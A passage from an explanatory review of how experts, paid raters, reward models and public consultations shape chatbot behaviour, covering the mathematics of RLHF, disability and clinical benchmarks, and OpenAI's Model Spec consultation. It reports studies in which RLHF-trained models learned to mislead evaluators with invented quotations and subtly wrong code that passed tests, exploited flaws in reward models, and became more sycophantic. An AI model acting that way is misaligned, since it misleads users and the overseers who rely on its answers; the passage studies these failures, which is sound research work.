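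Three psychiatrists are enough to show that such disagreement exists, but not how common each outlook is. More precise criteria may also help raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found substantial agreement among human raters who judged responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that the researchers had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. But the raters weren't clinicians, and people can agree that a response meets a criterion while experts still disagree about whether the criterion is a good one.

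An automatic grader can also rate a chatbot too highly. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk. They gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 46% of the time, while an early version of the automatic grader gave it 88% of the time. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour actively damaging 7% of the time, and the grader never did.

### What disabled people noticed

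Clinicians know about conditions, but the people who live with them may object to things that clinicians would not. In 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues ran focus groups with disabled people on how language models deal with disability, for a paper whose title begins "I wouldn't say offensive but...". The participants found subtle stereotypes, most of which a filter for offensive language would miss.

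Later comparisons tested whether models could recognise such problems themselves. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four models could spot language about autism but often missed that it was hurtful. The models tended to match keywords, while human annotators considered the context, the speaker and the likely effect. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reported a result more favourable to AI. Disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's notes as often as with those by trained members of the disability community. They preferred GPT-4o's style but valued the human notes for their emotional depth and cultural grounding.

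*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) let disabled people decide what to test for. The three Microsoft researchers held five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people. They then worked with disabled contributors to define 12 categories of harm, wrote 175 prompts and collected answers from three models. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the answers, with two assessing each one.

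Overt abuse was rare. In one case, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. A Deaf user who asked about careers got a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. A user with agoraphobia asked what could go wrong outside and got a thorough list. A clinician checking for factual errors might well approve the last two answers. Contributors also pointed out that scepticism does not protect users from every harm. For example, an overlong, disorganised answer tires a reader with dyslexia before she can decide to ignore it.

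The workshops also produced ways of testing models. Participants had noticed that models were more likely to discriminate when the question came from an employer or a policymaker. Prompts with no hostile intent also led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time.

Kim and colleagues ran two existing automatic filters on the same answers. One flagged 1% of the harmful answers and the other 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a hate-speech filter isn't designed to flag cooking advice, but a developer who relied on these filters would have missed nearly everything the annotators found.

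The annotators disagreed with each other on 27.2% of the answers, and they agreed on pity barely more often than they would have by chance. Each tended to rate the categories closest to their own disability as most harmful. A fifth person settled the disputes. This adjudicator had experience in provoking failures from AI systems but lacked the lived experience of disability that the project was meant to bring in, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience.

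### Who chooses the experts, and who decides

Whoever recruits the experts strongly influences the standard. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to adolescents in distress, more than 100 people answered an open advertisement. The team interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial, then added five through existing research contacts. All 12 were clinicians based in the United States. The selection was careful, but applicants needed a clinical licence, so teenagers could not apply.

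Experts also bring national standards with them. Zheng and colleagues' general list of criteria puts Chinese guidelines first and penalises models for suggesting drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. Under these criteria, a model could lose points for advice that an American physician would praise. In *InclusionMed*'s own collection, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable location were set in the United States.

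Recruiting people for their lived experience doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found their workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which leaves out disabled people who can't work or can't find a job. The team also had no direct experience of deafness, so they relied on workshops and published research. They acknowledge that working for an AI developer may have led them toward harms the company could fix. The Microsoft model, Phi-4, had the lowest rate of harmful answers of the three, though the annotators didn't know which model had written each answer.

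Clinicians try to speak for patients. The list that Zheng and colleagues' physicians used includes respect for a patient's ability to decide, the cost of treatment and the needs of people with impaired sight. But these are clinicians' ideas of what patients want, and few studies ask patients themselves. None of the five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* kept is mainly about help for patients and the public. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) comes closer by asking ordinary users as well as therapists to judge answers to mental health questions. Users who could tell which answers came from a model still rated those answers higher, yet people remained unsure whether such answers would help. These ratings are also first impressions, and a patient could say more after following the advice for a month.

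The developer also decides when to consult experts and how to use their advice. OpenAI says it maps possible harms and begins measuring them before it reviews its definitions with outside experts. The clinicians can object to a definition, but OpenAI decides whether to change it and whether to release the model. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had reservations. OpenAI's two accounts of the clinicians' work describe no procedure for telling them which recommendations it rejected, or why.

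The disabled contributors to *DisaBench* had more power, at least formally. The researchers dropped any proposed harm that contributors didn't recognise as meaningful, so contributors in effect had a veto. But they couldn't insist on adding a harm, because the researchers kept only categories they could also observe in models' answers. Contributors also can't stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly on the test.

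## Paid raters and the reward model

For most questions that expert criteria don't cover, developers have relied on a simpler judgment, in which a paid rater reads two answers and picks the better one. RLHF uses those picks to train the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a technique that all the leading AI companies use. The developer hires the raters, writes their instructions and decides which questions they see. Raters don't learn through this process what their choices changed.

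### From two answers to a changed model

Suppose a user asks how to tell her manager that she is exhausted. Answer A drafts a short email, and answer B suggests asking for a meeting. A rater picks A, and the developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. If 100 raters compare the same pair, perhaps 60 pick A and 40 pick B.

The developer then trains a reward model, often a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard method. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s. In this formula, the chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, r(A) and r(B):

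P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance. A gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, reproduces the raters' 60%.

To find the rewards, the developer minimises a loss, added up over all the comparisons:

Loss = Σ ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds little to the loss if the chosen answer already has a much higher reward, and a lot if it has a lower one. A gap of 2 in the right direction adds 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13. If 60 raters pick answer A and 40 pick answer B, the total loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's. A larger gap would add more loss from the 40 raters who picked B than it would remove from the 60 who picked A.

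Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, π stands for the probabilities with which the new model gives each answer, and π₀ for those of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The penalty weight λ sets how much that drift costs. If training finds the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

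π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

Suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. After training, the odds of A are exp(0.405/0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. With a weight of 0.5 it would give A 69% of the time, and with a weight of 1 it would match the raters' 60%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the starting model had given A only 1% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to just 37%.

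Whether 98% is a good result depends on why the 40 raters picked B. If they misread the answers, training has usefully removed their mistakes, but if they would rather ask for a meeting, the model now almost never gives them the answer they want. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. Many developers go further and reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote before fitting the rewards, so a 60–40 split is recorded as a win for A.

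A developer could avoid such extreme results with a heavier penalty, but that would also preserve more of the starting model's faults. If the penalty is too light, the model can raise its score without giving better answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled comparisons in place of human raters. Researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained a chatbot against the smaller models. The chatbot's score from the small models kept climbing, while its score from the large one peaked and then fell. After that peak, the chatbot was only getting better at exploiting the small models' mistakes.

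### Strength, reasons and minorities

A rater who finds answer A slightly smoother and a rater who thinks answer B could get the user sacked each contribute one pick. If raters split 50–50, the developer can't tell whether they all found the answers equally good or half strongly objected to A and the other half to B.

The reward model doesn't receive the raters' reasons either. It learns from patterns across many comparisons, and some patterns are easier to pick up than accuracy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) tested a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and found that its scores rose strongly with answer length and also tracked tone and sycophancy to some degree. If raters often prefer long answers because they contain more useful detail, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

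Minorities can lose even when they have much more at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and value an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0.9, while the other 20% value these answers at 0 and 1. On average, the answer that mentions the grant is worth 0.92 and the other 0.80. But 80% of raters drawn from these users would pick the answer without the grant. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with a penalty weight of 0.1 the trained model would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

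Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income "hidden context", because it affects the rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The instructions raters follow, their moods and their mistakes can be hidden context too.

### An election by Borda count

When raters disagree, fitting one reward to all of them works like a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

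When the loss is at its minimum, the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for an answer, averaged over its opponents, must equal the rate at which raters picked it. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's reward would reduce the loss. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

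Suppose a parent asks whether a 14-year-old may have wine at a family dinner. Three raters rank "no" first, "it depends" second and "yes" third. Two others rank "it depends" first, "yes" second and "no" third.

| Answer | Preferred to "no" | Preferred to "it depends" | Preferred to "yes" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "It depends" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Yes" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

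The answer "it depends" gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer "no" to it. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favouring breadth of acceptability. It can protect people from an answer that many of them detest, but can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparison. Without "yes", "no" would win 60–40. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding such copies can shift the rewards of all the other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

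Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who favour "no" claimed to prefer "yes" to "it depends", the count for "it depends" would drop to 40%, and "no" would win with 60%. Raters paid by the task have little reason to do this and rarely know which other answers are in the pool, but an organised group with a cause would have more reason to try.

Borda count can be a good stand-in for average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers correctly if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking can be wrong when a few people care intensely about particular answers, as with the Pell Grant. Even then, they warn that always deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

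Real reward models can't score every answer independently, since they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in some artificial cases, this leads a simple reward model to rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better.

### How much users can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much benefit users can lose on average because of this. They define a training method's distortion as the best average utility a model could have achieved, divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means users could have been twice as well off. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people pick the answer they like more. At β = 5, someone who gets utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of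 the time.

Their central example resembles the college chatbot. Suppose a fifth of users get utility 1 from a special answer and 0 from any other, while the rest get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. At β = 5, the minority nearly always picks the special answer, and each member of the majority picks it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. The special answer therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. So does every other answer, since everyone is indifferent among those. No number of single comparisons can reveal which answer is special, even though it gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others give 0.08.

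If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

or about 2.5 at β = 5. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's worst case is higher than this but no higher than its square, about 6.4. Once training has to stay close to the starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case in which raters mostly compared two answers with a third that the starting model almost never gave. The reward model fitted those frequent comparisons well and misjudged the first two answers, which were the only ones the trained model could realistically choose between. The same bounds apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

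*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, is more favorable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives. When the two match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best rate any method can achieve. This suggests collecting comparisons on the current model's own answers instead of reusing old comparisons. Doing so wouldn't help the minority in the example above, because no method can find their answer from single comparisons.

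### PRISM and the choice of raters

All these results take the group of raters as given. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the group changes. In late 2023, they paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The slider captures some of the strength of a preference, which a single pick does not, but two people may give different scores to answers they like equally.

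In the survey, most people agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered. They disagreed about whether a model should share their values, with answers averaging 54 and spread across the whole scale.

The ranking of the models changed with who rated them and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model climbed seven in Africa. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. GPT models ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, often on coding and other practical tasks.

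Some of this was due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. A developer who relies on 100 raters may therefore get a ranking that depends on who happened to sign up. Longer answers scored higher and refusals scored lower, but these and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

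The researchers then simulated giving one group the power to choose a model for everyone. Small groups were more likely to choose a model that served the population badly, and groups made up only of men tended to choose models that left everyone else worse off. In the US sample, groups of 100 white participants chose models that served the population better on average than those chosen by representative groups of 100. But those models left non-white participants worse off, which the average concealed. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside three random others.

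PRISM probably overstates disagreement on everyday tasks, since Kirk and colleagues sought out controversial subjects. But it may understate disagreement across the world, because all the participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The researchers also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words, so the ratings are weak evidence about longer ones.

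### Answers raters cannot check

Asking different people doesn't help if none of them can tell which answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. They used small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems, and compared each before and after RLHF. For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which was meant to imitate how people check code.

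The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
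|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

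A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on the cause. It found that the original code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considered the reward models' limited information part of the design, but the original paper didn't mention it.

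Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the specialised reward model or the programming experiment, whose code had also cut off about a third of the problems. So Wen's figures are good evidence that people accept polished wrong answers, but they don't reliably measure how often ordinary RLHF produces them. A developer who asks raters to judge long documents they have only skimmed could still recreate the original conditions.

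Chandna and colleagues share the general worry, and other work supports it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. On a test about shopping, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression.

*RLHS* (2025) points to the timing of the rating as one cause. A rater who prefers the reassuring answer about ibuprofen and warfarin chooses it before seeing whether the father bleeds. The researchers had an AI simulate what would happen after the advice, and collected feedback only then. Models trained this way served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. The method depends on the simulation, though, and an AI that doesn't know about the drug interaction would wrongly simulate the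 father staying healthy. Thumbs-up clicks, which developers can also use as a reward, usually come before the consequences are known too.

### More than one reward

Several proposed fixes preserve more of the disagreement among raters that a single reward removes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists some of them, including MaxMin-RLHF, which fits separate rewards to different groups and trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This requires more than one comparison from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough to recover the different types of preference, at least under certain mathematical assumptions.

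Siththaranjan and colleagues instead had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to show which was which. On pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The new model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers used the low end of its range as the score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. When they used the average of the range, the new model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so the benefit came from giving lower scores to answers that divide raters. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the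 reward models.

### Different answers for different people

Personalisation avoids part of the conflict, because people who want different answers can each get their own. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that serves several overlapping groups at once and needs only one comparison per person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. With a single policy for everyone, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have pleased it 28% more. Their method reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08.

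Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice of roast doesn't harm anyone else. The developer also has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, so the college chatbot's developer would need to know every student's family income. Brodkey and colleagues show that the benefit depends on how well the groups predict preferences. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, but if the groups don't predict preferences at all, the worst case is no better than before.

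Reward models still have trouble using information about individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested them on pairs of answers that were similar in general quality but differed in how well they suited a particular user, and found that even the best current models had significant difficulty. Personalisation can also amplify sycophancy, since a user with a false belief may well prefer answers that agree with it.

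### Choosing the voting rule openly

A developer could choose a voting rule instead of getting Borda count by default. The best-studied alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a single reward. It aims to produce a model whose answers no rival model could beat in more than half of comparisons. In the wine example, that model would answer "no", which wins against both other answers. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pick among the three at random. A user who asked twice might get different advice, which is less acceptable for medical questions than for dinner ideas.

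Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on drift. This is strong evidence about the worst case but not about typical cases, and Oko's result narrows the advantage over ordinary RLHF. In the coffee experiment, Nash learning produced the single policy with the 1.28 distortion, so being optimal for the whole population didn't protect every group.

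Other rules remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* takes random dictatorship as its main example, in which the developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because a report counts only when it decides the outcome. But one eccentric rater could then decide for millions of people.

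### Raters with AI help

The main proposal for answers that raters can't check is to have other AI models point out the problems. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared this with advice from a single model on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate made people more accurate and better at judging how confident to be, even when they began with strong beliefs. The judges were all fluent English speakers in the United States, and researchers could verify every claim.

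More recent results are similar. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate improved human judges' accuracy and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Advice from a single model made people more confident without making them more accurate, and simply giving each rater a chatbot could have the same effect.

These experiments tested people's judgments but did not train models on them. A chatbot trained against debate-assisted raters might learn to win debates with wrong answers, much as Wen's model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Debate also helps only with questions that have a right answer. When raters split 60–40 over the email and the meeting, both sides may have been right, and no critic could settle that disagreement.

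### How far AI feedback has replaced raters

Developers can also have an AI model compare answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace raters' picks in training the reward model. *RLHS* cites earlier research in which AI feedback produced results similar to human feedback. AI feedback is also far cheaper, so developers can collect comparisons on the current model's answers as often as they like, which Oko's result suggests is worth doing.

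By 2026, raters' picks were no longer the only important source of reward. Developers can often check answers automatically in mathematics and code. Where they can't, the dominant forms of feedback are pairwise preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria like HealthBench's), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). AI models can both write and apply rubrics, and *JudgmentBench* notes a common assumption that rubrics generated from a reference answer are about as informative as those written by experts.

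Pairwise preferences therefore remain in wide use, but AI models now do much of the judging. None of these papers reports what share of comparisons still comes from people at any large developer, so they don't show that AI has replaced raters. Some of the human work has moved to earlier steps, where people write the principles, rubrics and reference answers. Some people also rank answers to help a developer revise its behaviour document. This shift gives a few people more influence over each model and gives ordinary raters fewer chances to notice problems.

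The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges are good substitutes for human judges. In the COVID-19 study, models instructed to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the effect of debate on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline. Wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones to panels of copies of the same model.

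*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation from five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in the other two, where the judges checked much less once they had seen a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. A developer could run the same test on its own models before letting them replace raters, at least for problems whose answers it can verify.

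## Public consultation on how models should behave

Members of the public can object to a specific sentence in a behaviour document, whereas raters' choices reach a model as numbers that outsiders can't read or argue with. The hard part for a developer is turning many people's opinions into a sentence that a model can follow. OpenAI has asked people to rank answers and inferred rules from the rankings. Anthropic once asked people to write the rules themselves, and has since turned to conversations with invited groups and interviews conducted by Claude.

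### From rankings to a proposed rule

By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted much broader public input in future, and it published the results of a fuller consultation that August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. A model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and could add their own. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec, which is long.

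Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues later published some of the prompts in *CoVal* (2026). One is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. Where the model's ranking differed from the participants' rankings, the Spec might need new wording or a different principle.

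Suppose a user asks for a speech in praise of a controversial senator. Most participants rank a rousing speech first, but the ranker puts a balanced summary first. A second model reads the participants' explanations and drafts an extra sentence for the Spec, perhaps one that allows such speeches for a general audience, whoever the politician is. The ranker then ranks the answers again with that sentence added. If the speech now comes first, the sentence becomes a candidate for the Spec.

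OpenAI automated this loop in two versions, one that looked for patterns across large batches of conversations and one that studied a single conversation at a time. Their proposals overlapped substantially. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals by hand, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated loop had missed. But this method would be very slow with a million participants.

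The automated loop keeps any wording that changes the model's ranking, so the results can depend on which model is used, as OpenAI acknowledges. A later model that has to follow the wording, or a member of the public who wants to know what it permits, may interpret it differently.

### How much 80% agreement means

Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

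The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. Chance alone would give 50% over pairs of answers. OpenAI also concedes that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. If it would have ranked most answers the same way without the Spec, the 80% mainly reflects what people like in a chatbot's answer rather than what they think of OpenAI's rules. Researchers could test this by running the ranker with no Spec, or with another company's behaviour document, and measuring how far agreement falls.

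The figure also depends on the prompts. OpenAI looked for contentious ones, so agreement would probably be higher on prompts about recipes or spreadsheets. Including more questions about sex or elections would have lowered the figure.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where participants agreed with the Spec's intent but its wording was ambiguous. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy, and risks that don't show up when people rank answers to a single prompt.

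OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranked rules, which no user or business can override. Users can override some lower-ranked rules, such as those on tone, just by the way they write. OpenAI's reluctance to change the top rules put participants at a disadvantage, since their disagreements clustered around sex and politics, where its rules are among the firmest.

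OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the old and new wording of one change OpenAI adopted and its reasons for setting aside two other proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions. OpenAI (2025) released a new version of the Model Spec on 27 October, so readers can check what became of them.

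| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | In the October 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Adopted for content aimed at a broad audience | Allowed whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still barred |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards | Still barred, except in contexts such as art or science |

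The adopted change is small. The earlier wording already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that condition and adds that the permission applies regardless of the subject, so users can cite it if a chatbot refuses to write a speech for an unpopular candidate.

The Spec illustrates tailored persuasion with a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but not a pitch tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could get such a pitch by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Participants who preferred the tailored answer were probably thinking of one curious father, but OpenAI also had to consider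 a campaign that sent a similar request for every voter on its list. That makes its refusal easy to defend, even though it overrode what many participants wanted.

OpenAI had heard the request for erotica long before the survey. In the February version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. The October version has the same note. The survey showed that the demand extended beyond the people who had written in, but the note doesn't indicate that OpenAI had made a decision.

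The ban on erotica did change rank, however. In February it had "platform" authority, like the rules on privacy and hateful content. In October those rules moved to "root", which no message can override, while the ban moved to "system", which OpenAI can vary, for example by a user's age. OpenAI could now allow erotica for adults without first rewriting the rule, but neither version connects the change in rank to the survey.

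The October version also has a new example in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. Under the Spec, the model must write it. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the gaps in the survey, so the example may well have come from there. But comparing versions can't confirm this, because OpenAI changes the Spec for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback alongside problems found in internal testing, new safety policies and new products.

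OpenAI revised the Spec again in December 2025 to add principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI says in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that expert guidance informed these principles.

### Questions nobody asked the participants

OpenAI published a list of the exercise's limitations. The most serious may be the choice of prompts, because participants couldn't object to a rule that no prompt covered. Hitzig and colleagues name the 12 parts of the Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. The chain of command, which puts a business's instructions to the model above its customers', isn't one of the 12, so a participant who thought a shop's chatbot should put the customer first would have had no obvious place to say so.

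All participants had to be able to read English, though they could give reasons for their rankings in their own language. A Chilean participant could explain in Spanish why she disliked an answer, but the answer itself was in English. The exercise can't show whether she would have found the same advice rude or evasive in Spanish.

OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals. It had inferred a general rule from their reactions to particular answers, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It could have asked them, since 685 of them later returned for a follow-up study.

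### Seventeen people per question

That follow-up used the criteria participants had scored or written. Each person had rated criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should do this). Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable entries, such as "I like this", which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. On average, each prompt had about 15 criteria from roughly 17 people.

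Only about 17 of the 1,000 people surveyed responded to each prompt, so a 10–7 split could easily be chance. OpenAI can pool the answers to similar prompts, which helps if the prompts raise the same issue. But people may well want different things from an answer about polygyny in Senegal than from one about hiring women in an office, even though both are about gender.

Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two forms. The full set keeps criteria that contradict each other. The short version has at most four per prompt, chosen because they were rated highly and didn't conflict. For the prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set is to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is to give relevant Islamic context. The short version leaves out both. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality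 and simple analogies. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

They then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full set of criteria and 76% with the short set. All the answers were versions of an earlier favourite, so they were probably hard to tell apart.

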